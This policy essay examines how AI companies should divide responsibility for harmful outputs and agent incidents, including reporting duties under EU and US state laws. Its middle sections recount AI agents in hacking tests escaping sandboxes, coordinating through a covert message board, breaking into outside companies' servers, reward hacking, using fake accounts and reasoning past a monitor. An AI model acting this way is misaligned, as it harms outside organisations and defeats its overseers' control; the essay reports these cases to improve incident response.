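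OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But it gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the company now reports too many people or too few.

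The outcome of a referral can be hard to judge. In one case that OpenAI cited, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. The referral may have saved the child's life. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A referral should include both sides of the conversation where the law allows, because the replies may show whether the user was making plans or playing out a story.

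In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) would emphasize openness about how companies handle these cases. OpenAI has promised a public report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also struggled to get information. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September, and that the company has asked a court to review the order.

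Inside the company, a named executive with no responsibility for public relations should decide whether to refer a threat. If the trained reviewers think a threat is credible, the referral could go ahead by default unless that executive refuses in writing within a few hours. OpenAI already has a similar default for pausing runaway agents. This rule would produce some mistaken referrals, but it would also leave a clear record of who refused a referral.

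### What trust-and-safety teams can and cannot fix

Most content failures can reasonably stay with trust-and-safety teams, because their reviewers are used to reading remarks in context, can hear appeals, and can act against a user within minutes. These teams also have established routes for reporting some crimes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Staff can often identify child sexual abuse material by matching a file to a known one, but to assess a threat of violence they must judge what someone intends to do.

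The main argument against making the trust-and-safety team responsible for harmful outputs is that this team can't retrain the model. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, commenting on Meta's standards, distinguishes between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. A company that leaves its own product's answers entirely to moderators treats material it produced as if a user had posted it.

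Moderators may also be too few or too slow, although companies publish little evidence about this. In 2025, OpenAI said that a "small team" reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others (quoted in Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). OpenAI has many more conversations than a small team could read, so the team's work depends mostly on which ones the automated filters flag.

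The best recent evidence on speed comes from a test of ChatGPT's version for teenagers. Researchers at Common Sense Media, a non-profit, posed as 13- to 17-year-olds on more than a dozen accounts and brought up eating disorders, self-harm or suicide in chats of up to an hour. The accounts registered as their parents' received only a handful of alerts, according to Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* adds that some alerts came late. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the test is weak evidence of how the alerts normally perform, but it raises the question of how long families have to wait for protection after setting up the controls.

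OpenAI has since moved some of this work from reviewers into the product. In October, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on violence, and that the company could temporarily pause an account after repeated incidents. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that parents with linked accounts already get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Ending a chat takes no staff time and stops the model from continuing a dangerous conversation. But it may also interrupt a novelist, or someone describing an attack they survived, so reviewers still need to check a sample of the ended chats.

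A trust-and-safety team can be responsible for a case from the first flag to the decision about the user, as long as it can make demands of other teams. When the trust-and-safety team asks for retraining, the alignment team should have to accept the request by a set date or explain its refusal to the product executive. Reviewers should be able to challenge a rule they think is wrong and get an answer from the person who approved it while they are still handling the complaint.

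## Responding when an agent exceeds its instructions

When an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, a trust-and-safety team has no user to ban. The company whose systems the agent enters will see an intrusion, but there is no outside attacker. The cause may be the model's training, the sandbox that should have contained the agent, or the way a test was set up, and a different team is responsible for each. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this problem in the summer of 2026.

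### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service OpenAI ran internally. They exploited flaws in Artifactory to get online and also used it as a message board. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

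| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet from training runs | One internal team at OpenAI noticed |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and scanned the research network | On-call responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Security staff found the compromise and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
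| 8–10 July | Got online again and found exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its dataset servers | Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Continued probing OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
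| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's security staff followed up an alert, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company went public a day later |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue matters most for the division of responsibility. The responders had found the message board and knew that agents were using Artifactory to reach further into the network. OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but tracing the alert to ExploitGym may have reassured them, because a hacking test should produce hacking.

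Eight days later, the leaders handling the Artifactory outage did not know about the message board. Their staff handled the compromised server in the usual way, by closing the known holes, removing credentials and rebuilding. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day. Someone from the alignment team might have asked why the agents kept trying to get out, which patching the server could not explain. Several people saw part of the problem, but nobody had the job of putting the parts together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) instead describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

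### What each party named as the cause

OpenAI's report covers the lessons for security and alignment in separate chapters. In the security chapter, OpenAI blames previously unknown flaws in supporting software and calls for several independent controls, so an agent that defeats one still faces the others.

The alignment chapter starts with reward hacking. The agents were looking for a way to score well without solving the tasks, some of which may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded similar tricks. In one exercise, an agent asked to recreate a program broke into the system where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents adopted goals from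 one another. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI let two investigators from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. It also gives a different account of the motive. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

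OpenAI accepts that this belief kept many agents going, although its technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The difference affects which fix would work. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, but rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible might have. OpenAI says it is now expanding that kind of training.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read most of the material. Their investigation covered the agents involved, not OpenAI's staff, so the account of what OpenAI's responders knew and decided comes from OpenAI.

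Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists two weaknesses in how the platform processed datasets, both of which the company closed. Its staff revoked credentials, rebuilt affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing which model was behind it. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so they switched to an open model on their own servers. Safeguards of the kind a trust-and-safety team maintains had hindered another company's security team during an emergency. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready before an incident.

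OpenAI has since cut its research systems' access to the internet and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It says this monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It is also adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI safety response plan, because such events "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The procedure will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who decides. This suggests OpenAI will handle the next such event under its safety plan rather than its separate cybersecurity plan, with security staff taking part.

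### Anthropic changed its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left an internet connection open, but the instructions told Claude it had none. Anthropic concluded at the time that the incidents were closer to operational failures, since Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

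A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The company now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

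Anthropic reached this view by rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents and changing the information they received. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model still attacked when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. It had identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

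A clear statement of the test's boundaries would therefore probably have helped a lot with Opus 4.7 and much less with Mythos 5. One partner's mistake exposed both models to the internet, but the two incidents need different fixes, and the people who configure tests can make only one of them.

The incidents also affect who should do the monitoring. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. A separate monitor that blocks suspicious actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A company that relied only on reading its models' reasoning, the method alignment researchers know best, could miss cases where the reasoning itself is wrong.

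Anthropic's August post also mentions that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in April, before the July incidents, when the security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Product teams paused most new features during the effort, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic admits that the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

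OpenAI had a similar gap in its monitoring, which focused on the company's internal use of frontier models and their main training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. Both companies had switched off safeguards in hacking tests and then monitored those tests less closely than other work. It is easy to lose track of who is responsible for a test, because researchers want the result, security staff provide the sandbox, and an outside partner may have written the task.

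### Late discovery and late notice

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government in September.

OpenAI failed to detect what its agent had done between June and August. It knew after that, so the further delay was a decision. A company may need time to establish what its agent touched, but it can send a short first notice while it investigates. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, but Hugging Face had already announced a breach and was looking for the culprit. An organisation that hasn't noticed a breach can't ask about it, so it depends more on someone at the developer being responsible for telling it.

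Anthropic took even longer to find one of its incidents. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, and Anthropic found out in August, while collecting records for METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The results of a hurried first search are still worth publishing, as long as someone remains responsible for finishing the search.

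### Three ways to describe the failure

Many security specialists treat the model as an insider, like an employee who misuses legitimate access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* presents the Hugging Face breach to defenders this way. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law and compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

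On this view, the security team handles the incident. It can act without determining why the model acted as it did, and the victim needs much the same help whatever the reason. But a security team may treat the incident as resolved once it has fixed the vulnerabilities, as happened at OpenAI in early July. The comparison with an employee also fails when a company tries to remove the agent. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

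METR's investigators concentrated on the agents' reasoning, and Anthropic has emphasised alignment since September. If the failure is one of alignment, the alignment team is responsible for it and may need to change or halt training. The best evidence that it is an alignment failure is an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises where cheating had worked or could have. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Before this training, the model misbehaved less.

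This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Developers also have remedies besides retraining. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce, by a factor of more than 100, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

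Alignment teams also can't easily tell whether a repair has worked. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and the UK's AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they can tell when someone is testing them. An alignment team that closed an incident because the next model scored well would be assuming that better training explained the score.

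The third description is an operations error, which was Anthropic's position in July. Whoever ran the test, including any contractor, is then responsible. The fixes take little effort and are easy to check. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution. They should also write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents.

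However, this description would leave out much of what happened in an AISI test. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no faulty connection to fix, and the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. In OpenAI's case, the agents had to break out of a sandbox that its staff had tested. An AI developer also has a reason to describe such incidents as operational failures, because a misconfigured test reflects less badly on its product than a reckless model does.

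Responders should work from the security description in the first hours, since it leads to the fastest action and doesn't depend on a theory of the model's behaviour. They should not use it to decide when the incident is over, because the alignment team and the test's owner first need to explain their own parts in it.

### A joint response

Nobody is likely to know in the first hour which cause applies, so a company needs one sequence that works for all of them:

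1. The on-call responder stops the run and saves the logs, including the model's reasoning. Tracing the activity to an authorised test is not a reason to let it continue, unless the test's written scope allows that particular action.
2. The head of security appoints one incident lead, who can give instructions to researchers and engineers until the incident closes. An alignment researcher and the person who set up the test join immediately.
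3. The lead cuts off network access, revokes credentials and stops other copies of the model, including models derived from it.
4. The lead contacts the owners of any outside system the agent reached, even if the cause is still unknown, and has someone search older records for the same behaviour. Legal deadlines for notice may be shorter than the investigation.
5. Security staff explain how the agent got out, alignment staff explain why it tried, and the test's owner explains whether the task was possible and the boundaries were clear. They write one document, with a named owner for each repair.
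6. Security and alignment both approve the restart in writing.

The third step takes longer than it might seem. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version.

The incident lead should normally come from security, for the same reasons that the responsibility matrix assigns that team to detect misaligned behaviour. A security lead might close the incident once the systems are clean, so the restart also needs the alignment team's approval. A small company may have one person doing two of these jobs, but it can still ask the three questions in the fifth step separately.

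For the joint analysis, staff can rerun the incident in a sealed copy of the environment and change one thing at a time, such as making the task solvable, stating the boundary more clearly or restoring the normal safeguards. If the behaviour stops after one change, they know which repair to try first, though a model that recognises the copy as a test may behave differently. METR also wants outside researchers to investigate causes, and to ask whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would reliably address it. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first to establish basic facts. The lead should label early conclusions as provisional, since Anthropic's first explanation held for only about six weeks.

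### Who can stop a training run

Stopping a test usually costs little, but stopping a large training run leaves expensive computers idle and may delay a product. An engineer on call at night will therefore hesitate unless the company has explicitly given them the authority to stop a run.

OpenAI's newer alerts reduce the hesitation. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes under the pause-by-default rule described earlier. According to OpenAI, people still have to order the pause, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic, and the company is still working towards automatic shutdown. Together, the two periods could allow an hour of activity. On 11 July, the agents shared the first credentials on the message board 26 minutes after extracting them from Hugging Face's servers.

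Anthropic's monitor for tests blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and then alerts a person. That order works better for hacking tests, where a false alarm wastes only one run. In training, however, a model might learn to evade a monitor that keeps interrupting it, so Anthropic modified the version it uses there to avoid encouraging this. People will therefore still make some of the decisions to stop.

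AI developers have interrupted or delayed training before. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of work on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier point. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and withdrew more than 10% of the exercises until staff had fixed them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this kind of training while it used smaller runs to look for evidence of alignment. It reported significant costs and delays.

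A workable rule would let the incident lead pause any training run for up to 48 hours. Within that time, a named executive who isn't responsible for delivering the model would decide, under the company's existing decision rights, whether to extend the pause, which could then last longer than 48 hours. The executive needs a deputy, given the turnover among safety leaders. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that developers should give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of setting a fixed delay.

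The main objection will be that too many false alarms would lead staff to ignore the alerts. But dismissing alerts can also do harm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, which kept those exercises in use for longer. The named executive should therefore receive a short weekly list of every alert that staff decided not to act on, with the reason and the name of the person who decided. With such a list, someone at OpenAI with the authority to overrule the advice of 27 June would have seen it a week before the outage and two weeks before the breach.

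## Working out duties between providers, deployers and regulators

Many AI products involve both a provider, which makes the model, and a deployer, which uses it or builds it into a product. An incident lead can give instructions only inside one company, so nobody has authority over both when a flaw in the provider's model causes harm in the deployer's product. The law may also require only one of the companies to report the flaw, and that may not be the company that noticed it.

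### A report that two companies can refuse

Microsoft and OpenAI could both reject a report of a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot and still be following their own bounty rules. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase makes Copilot much more likely to obey instructions hidden in a document, but she hasn't yet built an attack that steals anyone's data. Microsoft's bounty covers third-party components of its service only if the report demonstrates a security impact on that service. Otherwise, its terms direct researchers to report flaws in an OpenAI model to OpenAI. OpenAI's security bounty excludes problems with model behaviour unless they have a verifiable security impact on a service it covers, and Copilot is Microsoft's service.

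This gap mostly affects early findings. Once a finder can demonstrate data theft, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak, Microsoft accepts the report even if the underlying weakness is in the model. But a fix would be most useful at the early stage, before anyone has been hurt.

One solution is to make the provider responsible for the first response. *Building Trust* (2024), by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at Red Hat, proposes this for models that anyone can download. People who find a security flaw would report it first to the model's provider, which would have the main responsibility for triage. The provider would also get the first decision on a CVE ID, much as under the CVE programme's rules.

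However, the same paper defines a vulnerability as a flaw in an AI system, not in a model. Its example is a model that produces unsafe images in response to some prompts. An application that never uses the model to make images has no vulnerability. This is sensible, but it gives the provider a reason to refuse a report of the flaw, since the provider often doesn't know what deployers have built. A deployer that has read the proposal can meanwhile tell the finder to start with the provider.

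Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that many people who release free models have little experience of handling flaw reports, and some have no process for it. A deployer whose provider can't triage reports has to triage them itself or choose a different model.

To help divide the work after an attack, the deployer can send the same input to the bare model, without the deployer's instructions, tools and data. If the attack still works, the provider has something to fix, and the deployer usually does too, because it decides what the model can access. If the attack fails, the fault is probably in the product, although the bare model may be a slightly different version from the one the product uses.

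The rule suggested earlier for teams would also work for companies: whoever receives a report is responsible for it until someone else explicitly accepts it. A deployer may not be allowed to pass on a customer's conversation, but it can usually reproduce the flaw with invented data and send that instead.

### Flaws that several models share

Some attacks work on models from different developers, as two jailbreaks that CERT/CC publicised in 2025 did. A flaw in an open model can also pass to every product that someone builds by training the model further.

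Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn eight companies may have to fill in eight forms, each with its own categories and secrecy rules. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that model makers have no common method for handling reports. They say a report on either security or safety should include the context in which the finder discovered the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and evidence of its impact. A standard form with those fields would let the finder write one report and send it to all eight companies.

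The companies would then need a standard way to answer. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest VEX statements, in which a supplier declares whether a known vulnerability affects its product. A deployer could check these automatically, but they are only as reliable as the supplier's testing, as CERT/CC's contradictory entry for DeepSeek shows.

Flaws that transfer between models also require a coordinator, because the first company to hear about one has little reason to warn its competitors. A coordinator could test the attack on other models, notify their developers privately and set one publication date. The main risk is that attackers could steal the coordinator's collection of working jailbreaks. It could reduce that risk by deleting the exact prompts once the developers have them.

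Existing arrangements only partly fill this role. HackerOne's safe harbour and OpenAI's transfers between its own programmes don't ensure that a report reaches the other affected companies, and CERT/CC can't handle every jailbreak.

### Which failures must be reported

Companies can choose how to treat a finder's report, but some events create a legal duty to tell the authorities.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to protect those models' cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from these developers.

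Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to report serious incidents. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a vendor's guide, gives the deadlines. The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later, so companies have had little occasion to report under Article 73.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting.

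In the United States, three states have passed similar laws. California's *SB 53* (2025) came first. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same definitions. All three apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | To whom | First deadline |
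|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as applied by the code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The model's involvement in: serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days; 5 days; 10 days; 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure or widespread infringement of rights; a death; other serious incidents | National authorities | 2 days; 10 days; 15 days |
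| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A vulnerability that a malicious actor is exploiting | A national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
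| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | 72 hours |

In the three states, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.
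3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

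The EU and US states treat the theft of model weights very differently. Under the European code, a theft that amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days, even if nobody is hurt. In California, the same theft isn't a critical safety incident until it leads to a death or injury, which may happen long after the theft, if at all.

### A jailbreak

Suppose a deployer runs a chemistry tutor on another company's frontier model, and a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets instructions for a biological weapon.

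If the researcher reports the jailbreak and nobody has used it, probably none of these laws requires a report, because nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived its developer. The European code would treat this at most as a near miss, defined as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Providers include patterns of near misses in their reports on actual incidents. A provider could therefore learn of a very dangerous jailbreak, fix it, and never have to tell an authority.

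If someone uses the jailbreak to make a weapon that kills three people, the provider has ten days under the code, starting when it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

In the three states, whether the provider must report the deaths depends on what counts as "loss of control" of the model. Three deaths are far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, unless many more people were seriously injured. They would still count if they resulted from loss of control, but none of the three laws defines that term. A security specialist might argue that the provider lost control when an attacker defeated its safeguards. An alignment researcher would more likely use the term for a model that acts against everyone's instructions, and this one did what its user asked. The provider must notify New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours if the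 specialist is right, but may not have to notify it at all if the researcher is right.

The 24-hour duty also applies only to critical safety incidents. The state laws therefore probably would not have required OpenAI to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, even if they had applied in Canada.

Labelling the jailbreak a vulnerability could bring in another authority. Sidhpurwala and colleagues count it as a loss of confidentiality when a model produces information that could cause widespread damage and isn't generally available, which would make the jailbreak a security vulnerability. If the chemistry tutor is software sold in the EU and a criminal is exploiting the jailbreak, the deployer might have to send a warning under the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours. That warning would come from a different company and go to cybersecurity officials instead of the AI Office. If the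 companies follow NIST and put jailbreaks outside confidentiality, integrity and availability, the duty to warn probably doesn't arise.

### An agent intrusion

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's staff linked the attack on Hugging Face to their agents. Each deadline in the table runs from that date. The table shows how the laws, including the two that had not yet taken effect, could apply to such an event.

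| What the company calls the event | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident, under the New York or Illinois law | The state authorities | 23 July |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, under the European code | AI Office | 25 July |
| Serious harm to property, under the European code | AI Office | 4 August |
| Critical safety incident, under California's law | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
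| A test that went wrong without serious harm | Nobody | None |

Under the European code, the incident fairly clearly counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, because the code gives cyberattacks as an example and the agents ran code on another company's servers. Companies that sign the code commit to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which weakens a possible objection from OpenAI that a model under test isn't yet on the market.

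The state definition is harder to apply. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could fit. The exception for tests may not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But breaking out through a software flaw isn't obviously deceptive. The agents' use of a package service as a message board comes closer to deception, if they meant to hide it.

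The definition covers only deception of the company that made the model, so it excludes Mythos 5's use of fake accounts against an outside developer, even though that was plainly deceptive.

The 2025 version of New York's law was broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that an event could qualify if it suggested that a model could cause critical harm. One example was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". That is close to a definition of misaligned behaviour, and it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face much more clearly. If officials had read it loosely, it would also have covered many small mistakes. The governor signed an amendment in March 2026 that brought the law close to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

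The Cyber Resilience Act might apply to a third company, the maker of the software whose flaws OpenAI's agents exploited. If the same thing happened now, that maker could have a duty to report the flaws, but it would first have to learn about them from OpenAI. The act refers to exploitation by a malicious actor, and the maker could argue that the event was an accident with no such actor, because nobody had told the agents to attack. It might then have no duty under the act. If it treated the agents as attackers, it would have a day to send its first warning.

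The reporting rules in the European code and the three state laws do not require a developer to notify an organisation its agent has broken into, so they would not have sped up OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face or Medicare. Notifying the victim remains a separate task for the incident lead.

### The company that knows and the company that must report

The state laws impose duties on the company that trained the model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York's law doesn't regulate deployers as a separate class. A deployer that lightly retrains someone else's model probably also falls outside these laws, because it hasn't itself used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer.

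But the deployer often sees the harm first. If a customer of the chemistry tutor complains about a dangerous answer, the complaint goes to the tutor's maker. The provider's deadline under the European code doesn't start until the provider learns that its model was involved, so a deployer that closes the complaint without telling the provider delays the report.

Signatories to the code undertake to make it easier for deployers, users and other outsiders to report serious incidents to the provider or directly to the authorities, and to tell them which channels exist. They also undertake to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. In all three states, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so a deployer can go directly to the state if the provider doesn't respond.

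A provider's deadline for reporting an incident may start even if the provider rejects the report that describes it. New York's 72 hours run from when a developer decides that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses only the second test. A rejected bug bounty submission could contain enough facts to meet that test, and so could an alert that on-call staff decide not to act on, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. A regulator would have to decide whether everything the most junior responder knows counts as the company's knowledge.

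Providers and deployers can also dispute who is to blame. The state laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. A provider could argue that the deployer's tools did the damage, and the deployer could reply that the model's outputs triggered them. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm.

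### What nobody has tested

*EU AI Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that the European code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The code's glossary defines the theft of weights in detail, but not what makes a cybersecurity breach "serious". The state laws use similarly open phrases, including "materially contribute", "loss of control" and "materially increased catastrophic risk". Companies have to interpret these terms with little help from regulators or courts.

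Enforcement had little chance to begin by December 2026. The Illinois governor signed the state's law in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's. Until then, neither state can penalise anyone for failing to report. After that, either Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must report too.

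California's law has been in force since the start of 2026, but outsiders can't see how companies have used it. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that companies may remove what they consider trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

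Anonymised totals will give little information about who was responsible for an incident. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the AI law research institute LawAI, adds that it is unclear what consequences a report will have. If a state receives no reports in a year, there may have been no incidents, the thresholds may have been too high, or companies may have chosen labels that avoided the duty to report.

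The authority that receives reports may also change. All three states would let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead if officials designate one, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

### Deciding before the label is settled

A company can avoid most of these problems by keeping the facts separate from the legal label. The incident lead writes one record of what the model did, who was harmed, which company's systems were involved and when each employee learned of it. Legal staff then compare that record with every law that might apply, including laws the responding team may not know about, such as the Cyber Resilience Act when a trust-and-safety team handles a jailbreak.

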